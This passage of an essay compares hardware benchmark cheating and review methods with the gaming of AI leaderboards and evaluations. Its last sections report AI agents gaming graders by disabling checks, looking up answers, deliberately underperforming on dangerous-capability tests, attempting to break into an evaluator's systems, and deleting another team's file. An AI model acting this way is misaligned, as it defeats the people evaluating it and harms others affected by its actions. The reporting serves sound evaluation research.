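Nobody at Intel may have set out to cheat. A reader of ServeTheHome pointed out that compiler makers run the same tests before every release, so their compilers naturally become tuned to those tests over time. SPEC's rule applies either way, because it depends on which programs benefit, not on intent.

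The rules for the 2026 suites are more exact. SPEC now bans "benchmark specials", meaning optimisations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written code. An optimisation counts as one if, for example, it recognises a SPEC program by name or the compiler contains pieces of SPEC's code. The vendor can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%. The vendor runs the program ten times with the optimisation and ten times without it, then compares the medians. If the evidence is conflicting or inconclusive, SPEC considers looser signs, such as whether an open-source community compiler has adopted the optimisation.

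This makes Futuremark's vague idea of helping "applications in general" measurable. But the requirement is easy to meet, since a vendor with thousands of programs to choose from could probably find one that gains 2%. If there was also evidence of benchmark-specific tricks, SPEC would then have to rely on judgement.

SPEC's processor benchmarks have no independent auditor, and SPEC says it assumes testers are honest. Competitors do much of the checking. When a company submits a result to SPEC's website, other committee members typically have two weeks to examine it. The main reviewer shouldn't work for a company whose technology affected the score. If the committee rejects a result, the company can appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board.

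Companies can also publish results elsewhere without review. Any SPEC member can then demand the raw files and use them in public. The company must supply them within ten working days. In SPEC's example, Company A advertises a score of 1,000. Company B requests the files, finds that A needed 50 chips, and can say publicly that its own machine scored 999 with 25.

This system benefits from rivalry, because AMD has a strong incentive to look for tricks in Intel's results. It is less likely to catch a practice that suits all the members. Buyers also have little say. They can read the published results, but only members can demand files, and commercial members must pay dues to vote.

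MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a similar system for MLPerf, its benchmarks of how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies submit their results and the code that produced them, then review one another's submissions before MLCommons publishes anything. The rules for the tests of running models forbid systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently. An auditor can also examine up to two submissions in each round of these tests. The reviewers may choose one, and the other is picked at random, so a company can be audited even if no rival complains.

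### A benchmark can be unfair without any cheating

BAPCo, the Business Applications Performance Corporation, is a consortium that writes SYSmark, a test of how quickly a computer runs office and creative software. AMD resigned from it in June 2011 and refused to endorse the new SYSmark 2012 (AMD, 2011). NVIDIA left without giving a reason. VIA, a smaller processor maker, also left, saying the test didn't reflect how people use their computers.

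AMD objected to the choice of tasks that counted toward the SYSmark 2012 score. According to TechSpot's *AMD, VIA, Nvidia quit benchmark group due to Intel bias*, AMD's marketing chief said that a large part of the score came from compressing files and turning scanned pages into text, which ordinary users rarely do. AMD wanted the graphics processor to count for more. Walton (2011), in *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*, acknowledged that this was partly self-interest, because AMD was selling chips with much better built-in graphics than Intel's. But Walton also noticed that the benchmark used old versions of Internet Explorer and Firefox, although newer versions had begun to use the graphics processor.

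BAPCo replied that each member had one vote, that AMD had voted for over 80% of the steps in SYSmark 2012's development, and that the consortium had supported every proposal AMD made. It also accused AMD of breaking a confidentiality agreement. AMD said BAPCo had threatened to expel it after an earlier complaint, but BAPCo denied making the threat.

These claims can all be true, except for the last pair. AMD could have agreed with most decisions and still lost the few that determined the weights. Suppose one chip is 20% faster at compressing files and another is 20% faster at browsing the web. Whoever sets the weights decides which chip wins, even if neither vendor cheats. Rules against benchmark detection don't solve this problem, and neither does giving each member one vote, because a majority can outvote the company that the weights hurt.

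After the three companies left, Intel was the only maker of standard PC processors among BAPCo's listed members. BAPCo could still publish SYSmark, but it was harder to present it as a benchmark the whole industry had agreed on.

### What the penalties cost

Nobody paid a fine in any of these cases, and the effect on sales is unknown. The penalties were mostly lower scores or some damage to a company's reputation.

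NVIDIA's penalty was light. Futuremark's patch removed most of what NVIDIA had gained, at least for reviewers who installed it. But NVIDIA then got a public statement that it hadn't cheated, and was back in the membership programme within three months.

SPEC's notes probably hurt Intel even less. The notes help buyers who look up an old result see the problem, but customers had already been using those scores to choose servers for a year or more. An annotation is a strong deterrent only if it is published while the product is still new.

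Delisting is more visible. About a month after Saityo's video, UL Solutions removed the scores of the REDMAGIC 11 Pro and 11 Pro+ and put both phones, unranked, at the bottom of its list of the best smartphones. SPEC took much longer to act. Android Authority questioned the point of boosting a score if the benchmark maker then excludes the phone from its ranking.

Expulsion is the harshest penalty, and none of these benchmark makers used it. A consortium that expels a big vendor loses that vendor's fees and engineers, and some of its own claim to represent the industry. Vendors can inflict the same losses by leaving, as NVIDIA did to Futuremark before the audit and AMD did to BAPCo.

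### Sponsors inside the benchmark

3DMark still takes money from hardware companies. In June 2026, UL Solutions' *Announcing our next generation 3DMark GPU Benchmark and its first sponsor* (2026) identified the sponsor as Thermal Grizzly, which makes cooling products. The power supply maker Seasonic became a sponsor in July, and UL Solutions' *Seasonic joins as a sponsor of the next 3DMark GPU Benchmark* (2026) states that Seasonic's logo will appear inside the benchmark.

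Neither company competes in graphics chip rankings, so these deals worry me less than NVIDIA's membership fee would. Lenovo, an earlier sponsor, was closer to the rankings because it sells gaming computers, which buyers compare using 3DMark. According to TweakTown's *3DMark Speed Way*, Lenovo partnered with UL to place its Legion gaming products in that benchmark's scene.

The design of the new benchmark may matter more than its sponsors. Users will be able to run it at full 4K resolution or with upscaling and frame generation, in which AI fills in detail or whole frames that the card hasn't drawn. Several vendors make this technology, and UL Solutions will choose which versions to include. This resembles the vendor-specific approach Futuremark said in 2003 that it would consider, with the advantage that users can see which technology is running and compare it with the plain 4K test. Chip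 makers will still want to influence which versions UL Solutions includes.

### Rules for AI leaderboards

AI leaderboard operators should write their rules before the first dispute. Futuremark published its driver rules four months after accusing NVIDIA of cheating, and by then any rule would have looked like a judgment on NVIDIA. LMArena, which runs a well-known AI leaderboard, also tightened its policies after a controversy over a special version of a model that Meta had entered.

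Some of SPEC's rules would work for AI with little change. SPEC requires the tested system to be on sale within three months of publication, and expects others to be able to reproduce the score. A leaderboard could likewise require developers to enter the same model customers will get, and to disclose the settings. It could also copy SPEC's practice of keeping a disqualified result on the page with the reasons, so readers can judge the decision.

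The test for benchmark specials would be much harder to apply to AI. A compiler maker can switch an optimisation off and run the program again, but an AI developer can't switch off a batch of training data in a finished model. To measure the data's effect, the developer would have to train another model without that data, which could be very expensive. Rival developers couldn't easily check either, because the training data is usually secret. They could examine a model's answers and settings the way SPEC members examine raw files, but this wouldn't show whether the questions were in the training data.

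The BAPCo dispute suggests that developers shouldn't control the choice of tasks or their weights, even through a fair vote. They know better than most people what their models are good at. A leaderboard's operators can ask for developers' advice and publish it, then leave the decision to people who don't sell models. Publishing the score for each task also helps, because readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.

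Tests for dangerous abilities need different rules, because delisting only hurts a company that wants to be listed. If a model recognises a bioweapons test and deliberately does badly, its developer may lose nothing when the evaluator throws out the result. A penalty would have to affect something the developer wants, such as permission to release the model.

UL Solutions' rule about default settings doesn't suit these tests either. Testing a phone at its default settings makes sense because most buyers will use it that way. But an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to test it at the settings that give its best performance, the equivalent of a phone's Diablo mode.

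## How did reviewers build measurements that others could check?

For years, reviewers summed up a graphics card's speed in a game by its average frame rate, the number of pictures it drew per second. Anyone with the same card and game could repeat the measurement, but a card that ran smoothly and a card that kept freezing could have the same average.

### From frame rates to frame times

Suppose a graphics card draws 59 frames in 10 milliseconds each, then takes 410 milliseconds to draw the next. It has drawn 60 frames in one second, so it averages 60 frames per second, the same as a card that takes 16.7 milliseconds for every frame. But on the first card, the picture visibly freezes for about two fifths of a second.

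In September 2011, Scott Wasson of the review site The Tech Report published *Inside the second*, which looked at how long each frame took. The site already reported low frame rates and graphs of frame rate over time. These wouldn't have revealed the freeze above, because a frame rate counts the frames in a whole second, and that second contained 60.

Reviewers already counted frames with a utility called FRAPS, which could also log the time of each one, so Wasson didn't need new equipment. Part of the idea was older, too. TU Wien's *Presenting game benchmark results*, a web page from the days of Windows XP, suggests sorting the frame times to find the frame rate that a game exceeds 95% of the time. But Wasson was the one who got other review sites to change how they tested.

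Reviewers still needed a way to fit thousands of frame times into a chart. Since 2014 the review outlet Gamers Nexus has published "1% lows" and "0.1% lows", which average the slowest 1% and 0.1% of frames. In a one-minute run, one frame might take 410 milliseconds and all the others 10. The average would be 99 frames per second, and 99% of the frames would take no longer than 10 milliseconds, so neither figure would reveal the freeze. The 1% low would be 60 frames per second and the 0.1% low would be 13, which should make a reviewer suspicious. Burke, Lathan and Thang (2025), who work for Gamers Nexus, warn that these lows are still averages and can hide problems. They use the lows to decide when to look at the full graph.

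The new measurements embarrassed AMD by showing that its cards stuttered much more than NVIDIA's. According to *AMD Comments on GPU Stuttering, Offers Driver Roadmap & Perspective on Benchmarking* (Smith, 2013), AMD had compared its overall speed with NVIDIA's, but never stutter. AMD had assumed that games and Windows were to blame and that everyone's cards had the same problem. Once it looked, many of the faults were easy to fix. AMD said that fixing the stutter in Borderlands 2 also raised overall performance by nearly 13%.

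FRAPS has a serious limitation, though. It logs the moment when a game hands a frame to Windows, before the driver and the card process it. Up to three frames can then wait in a queue. If a game hands over one frame late and the next early, the queue may even out the gap, so the player sees steady motion while FRAPS records a stutter. FRAPS is also bad at showing what happens when two cards share the work. Both AMD and NVIDIA told AnandTech that it was the wrong tool for measuring stutter.

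Vendors had complained about reviewers' measurements before, usually when their products were behind. According to AnandTech, NVIDIA campaigned against average frame rates when its GeForce FX cards were doing badly in benchmarks, and Intel did something similar in the early years of the Pentium 4. Both stopped when their products improved. AnandTech considered this unfortunate because additional measurements would have helped readers.

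### NVIDIA's tool and AMD's missing frames

In March 2013 NVIDIA released FCAT, the Frame Capture Analysis Tool, which measures what reaches the screen. Smith's *FCAT* (2013) explains how it works. A small program adds a coloured bar to each frame as it leaves the game, changing the colour every time. A second computer with a video capture card then receives the graphics card's output as a monitor would and records it 60 times a second.

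A new frame can replace the old one partway down the screen, so a single captured picture may contain slices of several frames. FCAT finds each slice by its colour and measures its height. Each picture lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a slice that fills a quarter of the screen was visible for about 4.2 milliseconds. A slice 20 lines high on a 1,080-line screen was visible for only about 0.3 milliseconds. Reviewers call frames this thin runt frames. They raise the frame rate that FRAPS reports but add almost nothing to what the player sees. If a colour in the sequence never appears, the system dropped that frame.

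AMD's CrossFire and NVIDIA's SLI let two graphics cards take turns drawing frames. PC Perspective's *Summary of Data and Early Thoughts* (2013) reports that in three of six games, adding a second Radeon HD 7970, which cost over $400, brought no appreciable benefit. In Sleeping Dogs at a resolution of 2560×1440, nearly half of the AMD pair's frames were runts. Excluding runts, the pair delivered 33 frames per second, the same as one card. A second GeForce GTX 680 raised NVIDIA's result in the same game from 24 to 46 frames per second. When PC Perspective connected three monitors to the AMD pair, the system dropped about every other frame in all six games.

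This was very convenient for NVIDIA, which had written both the program that adds the coloured bars and the one that reads them. PC Perspective's *How Games Work* (2013) acknowledges that NVIDIA had a lot to gain. After more than a year with access to the source code, the site's editor had found nothing underhand. PC Perspective promised to release the scripts that turned the raw data into graphs, but NVIDIA kept the source code of the colouring program private, citing patent and liability concerns, so readers had to take the editor's word for that program. Guru3D's *An introduction to FCAT benchmarking* also judged the tool reliable, mainly because it was largely open.

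The results were better grounds for trusting the tool. With one card in the computer, PC Perspective got basically the same frame rates from FCAT as from FRAPS. AMD's card beat NVIDIA's in most of these tests, and in Sleeping Dogs it was 23 to 37% faster, depending on the resolution. A tool that favoured NVIDIA wouldn't have produced those numbers. Pairs of NVIDIA cards avoided runts with a feature that spaces frames evenly, and PC Perspective had seen the same fault on NVIDIA's cards when that feature was off. Reviewers could also play the recordings back and look at the coloured bars themselves.

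Other outlets then tested AMD's pairs. Tom's Hardware's *Challenging FPS* found that in F1 2012, an AMD pair drew 13.1 more frames per second than a player would usefully see. FRAPS came closer to the useful number in that game, the opposite of what Tom's Hardware expected. These outlets all used NVIDIA's software, so a mistake in it could have misled them all. But AMD, which had the most reason to look for such a mistake, accepted that it had a problem and promised a fix within two to three months. The fix arrived on 1 August, about four months later, and Smith's *AMD Frame Pacing Explored* (2013) credits journalists led by Wasson with the investigation behind the fix.

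FCAT measures when a frame appears, but not which moment of the game it shows, and this limitation took longer to address. In a flipbook whose pages turn at a steady pace, a ball will still seem to jerk if the artist moved it one centimetre on one page and three on the next. Burke and colleagues call this mismatch "animation error". In Far Cry 5, they measured 0.13 milliseconds of it per frame with one GTX 1080 Ti and 2.31 with two, although the pair's frame times looked reasonable. They point out that delaying frames at the last stage to space them evenly can cause this error. A vendor could therefore get a better FCAT result while making the motion worse.

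They took these measurements with PresentMon, an open-source tool. The idea of animation error came from Tom Petersen, an engineer who had promoted FCAT at NVIDIA and later worked on PresentMon at Intel. The tool can't yet measure the error for AI-generated frames, because those frames have no in-game time to compare against. Burke and colleagues think a solution may depend partly on NVIDIA's cooperation.

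### Ordinary controls

Reviewers make their results checkable mostly by keeping the rest of the computer the same while they swap the part under test, and by reporting what else was in the computer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon HD 7990* lists the power supply, the operating system and the version of each graphics driver, including a prototype driver from AMD that readers couldn't yet get. A reader who gets a different score can check the list for the reason.

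*Our Laptop Performance Tests*, the published method of the review site RTINGS, specifies a room temperature of 21°C. Laptops slow down when they get hot, so a warm room could lower one by a few places in a ranking. RTINGS also leaves at least a foot of space behind the laptop, uses its original charger and updates its firmware before testing. It averages several runs to reduce the effect of chance.

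Games are also hard to test consistently because no two people play them alike. PC Perspective's *In case you missed it…* (2013) describes playing the same repeatable section of Battlefield 3 for 60 seconds with each set of cards. The reviewers measured that section with both FRAPS and the capture system. If the two measurements disagreed, the player's actions were unlikely to be the cause.

Vendor embargoes add another check, though that isn't their purpose. When an embargo lifts, many outlets publish tests of the same product on the same day. They have usually worked separately, using different computers and games. If one outlet reports that a new card is 30% slower than the others found, its readers will ask why within hours. The outlet may have a faulty card or a wrong setting, or it may have found something the others missed.

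The same deadline can also lead to worse testing. AnandTech couldn't finish its FCAT tests before NVIDIA's embargo ended, so Smith published an explanation of the tool first and held back the results until they were complete. A less patient outlet, or one more worried about losing readers, might have published incomplete results.

### Two failures

In October 2018, Intel published gaming results it had commissioned from Principled Technologies, a testing company. The results compared Intel's new Core i9-9900K processor with AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X. Intel's embargo kept independent reviewers from publishing until later that month, so for a while these were the only detailed results buyers could see.

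Principled Technologies had turned on "Game Mode" in AMD's tuning software, which switched off four of the 2700X's eight cores. AMD had designed the mode for much larger processors. Principled Technologies had also given the Intel chip a better cooler. Reviewers discovered all this because the company had published its settings.

Steve Burke of Gamers Nexus went to Principled Technologies' office with a camera and interviewed one of its founders. The company then repeated the tests with all eight cores running. News reports put Intel's lead at up to 50% in the first tests and at about 12% on average in the retest. The first figure is for the game most favourable to Intel, so the error didn't account for the whole difference. The Intel chip was still faster, but buyers comparing the two chips' prices would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two sets of results.

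Nobody has shown that Principled Technologies handicapped AMD's chip on purpose. A tester who works for one vendor probably knows that vendor's products better and has less reason to question a result the client likes. Publishing the settings didn't prevent the mistake, but it let outsiders find it within a day or so. If the company had published only a chart, outsiders might have had to wait for the embargo to end and then guess why their own results differed so much.

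The second failure was at Linus Tech Tips, one of the largest technology channels on YouTube, which had been building a laboratory to test products more rigorously. In August 2023, Gamers Nexus released a video documenting errors in the channel's work. Some of the channel's charts contained implausible numbers. In one review, the presenter complained about how a mouse glided, but he hadn't removed the protective film from its feet. In another, the channel tested a prototype cooling block on a graphics card it wasn't designed for, then criticised its performance. The block's maker, a small company called Billet Labs, had asked for the prototype back, but Linus Tech Tips auctioned it for charity.

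The channel's founder, Linus Sebastian, had defended the decision not to test the block again, partly by citing the cost of staff time. When Gamers Nexus published its video, he at first objected that it hadn't asked for comment beforehand. Two days later the company apologised. It stopped making videos for about a week and said it would publish less often, check its work more carefully before release and handle corrections better.

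Gamers Nexus competes with Linus Tech Tips for viewers, so it had something to gain. But viewers didn't need to trust Gamers Nexus, because most of the evidence was in videos that Linus Tech Tips had published itself. The case also shows why a laboratory doesn't guarantee accuracy. Linus Tech Tips had good equipment, but its schedule left staff too little time to notice when a number looked wrong.

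### The same test, a different score

Testers can run the same AI benchmark in many different ways, even though everyone uses the same questions and there is no room temperature to control, as there is in hardware testing. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, the science test on which it and Anthropic had got different scores for the same model. Each program used different wording to ask the model for an answer. The programs also had different defaults for temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

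These differences now matter less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a single run has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and chance alone could explain the whole range. Epoch AI adds that developers' own scores on this benchmark now match independent ones.

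Tests of AI agents vary much more. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and lets it work through a task in steps. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software bugs, changing the scaffold had a bigger effect than any other choice in the setup.

| What changed | Test and model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and temperature | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 74–80%, within chance |
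| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | up to 11% |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15% |
| Interface for sending requests | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's own figure | up to 3% |
| Interface for sending requests | tau-bench, MiniMax's own figure | 23 percentage points |

Epoch AI found that the biggest source of errors is the company that runs the model. Many companies host open models on their own servers and sell access to them. Some of them cut answers short or returned empty ones. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon's service through a reseller called OpenRouter, the setting for how hard the model should think had no effect, so all three levels performed the same. The companies were noticeably worse at serving newer models, which readers most want to know about.

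OpenRouter paid for the runs on its platform, so Epoch AI was taking help from a company whose service it was testing. Epoch AI disclosed this, as PC Perspective did with FCAT. It also published its data, and some of the faults it listed reflected badly on OpenRouter.

### Writing down what the tester did

Hardware reviewers gradually developed the habit of listing their settings, and readers complained when a reviewer forgot. AI researchers are trying to develop the same habit faster by writing standards.

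*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team behind it, which includes staff of METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist lists details to report, such as the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, how many times the tester ran the test, and how human experts scored. It also includes what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long the developer allowed for interpreting results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed.

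One of their examples shows why a benchmark's name isn't enough to identify the test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, but OpenAI had changed it from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that nobody could compare the score with scores on the original version.

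STREAM covers only the quality of the report. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could meet every criterion after running a weak test, but an expert reading the report could at least see that the test was weak. They suggest that the developer show any details too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

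*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that collects scores from leaderboards and other sources, puts them in a common format and flags missing information. The researchers applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one of the few basic settings needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing in 93.9%. When a developer and an outsider both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none.

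These figures may be a little unfair to testers. The system gathers many results automatically, so the database may lack settings that a developer mentioned in a footnote. But a buyer comparing models probably won't find the footnote either.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to keep full logs and to record the model's version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. It also asks them to run each question several times. If they adjust their prompts to get better answers, they should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another, because otherwise the prompt may only suit the questions it was adjusted on.

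The guidance also recommends a small trial run to see whether scores roughly match those published by the developer or others. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty provider, but a tester who looks for bugs only when the score disagrees with the developer's will tend to miss bugs that make the scores agree. Testers could reduce this bias by writing down in advance which checks they will run regardless of the score.

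Reporting error margins would prevent some arguments. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

### Is there a launch day for AI models?

AI has only a partial equivalent of many outlets testing one product at once. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in their collection had a score from only one party. Ten organisations can still test the same new model on ten different benchmarks, much as reviewers choose different games, and together their scores will give a fair idea of how good it is. But if one of them makes a mistake, readers can't detect it from the other nine scores.

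When several organisations report the same measurement, they often disagree, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 such groups. Reuel and colleagues note that their threshold doesn't account for chance, and a gap of that size means little on a test as short as GPQA Diamond. Some of the disagreements are therefore probably noise, and others come from the differences in scaffolds and providers that Epoch AI described. Readers can't tell which are which unless the settings are reported.

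More testers on launch day would help with public models, since anyone who can pay for access can run a public benchmark. But if five testers reach an open model through the same faulty provider, their results will agree and all be wrong, just as a mistake in FCAT could have misled every outlet that used it. At least one tester should use a different provider and write its own test code.

Tests of dangerous abilities are much harder to replicate. Often only a few evaluators can use the model before its release, and they keep their questions private. An outsider who doubts the result can't buy the model and run the same test, as reviewers could with AMD's processor. ISED suggests that evaluators could share sensitive material with vetted recipients such as governments and designated evaluation networks. One institute could then give its questions to another, which would run them separately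 and report its score before seeing the first institute's. The public would know whether the two results matched, without seeing the questions.

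## How are AI tests gamed, and do the hardware detection methods carry over?

Repeating a test can expose a tester's mistake, but careful testers can all get the same misleading score. The developer may have submitted a model that customers can't get, the questions may have been in the training data, or the model may have found a way to score well without doing the task. Disguising the test, which exposed test-specific behavior in NVIDIA's driver in 2003, helps with only some of these problems.

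### A special model for the leaderboard

LMArena, now known as Arena, shows people two answers to their prompt from anonymous models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from contests between pairs. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). This depends only on the gap between the scores, so a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

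In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. The launch announcement, quoted by the blogger Willison in *llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. The experimental one gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

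LMArena then tested the public version, which finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. The public Maverick was still a decent model. It ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

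Meta had a partial defence, because LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). But nothing told readers that the score didn't apply to the free model. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves.

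Meta chose which version of Maverick to send to LMArena, so the model didn't have to detect that it was being tested there. Running the same contests under another name would have produced about the same score. The closest hardware case is the drivers that vendors submitted to Microsoft with risky tricks turned off and then shipped with them turned on. Evaluators can catch this by testing what customers get, as hardware reviewers do when they buy a retail unit. Arena's current policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

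### Entering many versions and keeping the best

A developer can also get an inflated score for a model that customers can use. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They also collected a sample of contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models taking part under false names. They counted 27 from Meta, shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's leaderboard for models that handle images.

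The researchers worked out who had made each unreleased model by asking it several times, a method that TechCrunch notes isn't foolproof. Still, Sara Hooker, one of the researchers, said LMArena didn't dispute the findings when her team shared them before publication.

LMArena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could test 27 versions, release the one that did best and keep the other 26 scores private. This would raise its published score even if all 27 were identical. Different voters judge each copy against different opponents, so its score is partly luck. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of σ points, the best of two copies will on average score 0.56σ too high, the best of 20 about 1.9σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ.

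Singh and colleagues in effect ran a renamed-copy test of the LMArena leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap. It's right that the 17-point gap could easily be chance, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that chance variation.

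They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good enough to release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The size of the advantage is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer that tested 20 versions gained about 50 points, but a summary elsewhere in their paper gives an inconsistent figure of 100 points from ten versions. LMArena said the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

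These estimates probably measure different things. An 11-point gain from 50 tests implies a σ of about 5 points, which is roughly what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes. A 50-point gain from 20 tests implies a σ of about 27, so most of that gain must come from real differences in how much voters like each version. LMArena considers that part of the gain legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That's reasonable if voters prefer the version most useful to customers, but Maverick's long answers and emoticons are a reason to doubt that they do.

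Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops models and enters them on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. LMArena was defending its own product. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to on some points. LMArena complained that the study put open models' share at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. But the study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, or 38.6% in total.

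LMArena announced that it would label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and remove the label after 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three versions at once and a ban on withdrawing scores. Under LMArena's plan, a developer could still test ten versions and publish the best without a label.

### Questions in the training data

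Contamination can inflate a score without anyone choosing a favourable version. If a test question and its answer appear together often enough in the training data, the model can learn to produce the answer without learning to solve the problem. The developer can search the data for exact copies and delete them, but translations and paraphrases are much harder to find.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings published between 2014 and 2024. Contamination and gaming are among the recurring problems. The review shows how widely researchers worry about contamination, but not how much it raises a typical score.

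A tester can measure that by comparing scores on old and new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public set, and tried to match its difficulty. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

In 2025 the MathArena project compared models' results on that year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, with their results on the 2024 problems. It also looked at how well human contestants had done, because one year's contest may be harder than another's. It found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 problems. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete, so their figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

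A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from LMArena, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in a similar style. The version without LMArena data won 23.5% of its comparisons. When LMArena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The experiment still shows that training on a test's style can produce a large but narrow gain. New ArenaHard questions wouldn't have revealed how narrow the gain was, because the model had learned the style.

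### Agents that find a shortcut

An AI agent can use its tools, such as a web browser, to get a high score in ways the tester didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, the US government's testing institute, distinguish two ways. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example in a walkthrough published online. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a program it was supposed to fix so that the program passes.

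CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs. The figure was at least 4.8% on an internal test in which agents had to attack a server through a specified flaw. Agents had cheated on that test by crashing the server without using the flaw.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, found far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI did. It tested 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles. The average pass rate was 41.5% with cheated passes included and 26.1% without them, so about 15% of all runs were cheated passes, roughly fifty times CAISI's figure. The two studies used different models and tools, and CAISI describes its own number as a lower bound.

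The word "cheating" is also a little harsh, because the agents in these Dreadnode runs had a web search tool and nobody had told them not to look up the answers. When Kouremetis prohibited this and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. That's a large improvement from a few sentences of instructions, but 8.5% is still too much to ignore.

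UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security tasks with explicit rules, and all five sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more.

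In one case, a setup error by UK AISI made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to get around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Hardware reviewers don't face this risk, because graphics cards don't try to break into the systems used to test them.

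Cheating can leave an evaluator without a usable result. METR (2026) tried to measure the length and difficulty of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. If an agent cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the run as a failure understates its ability, and counting it as a success rewards the cheating.

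Other testers measure cheating itself. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and reports the average over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

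OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the table therefore don't mean much, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

### Disguising a test from an AI model

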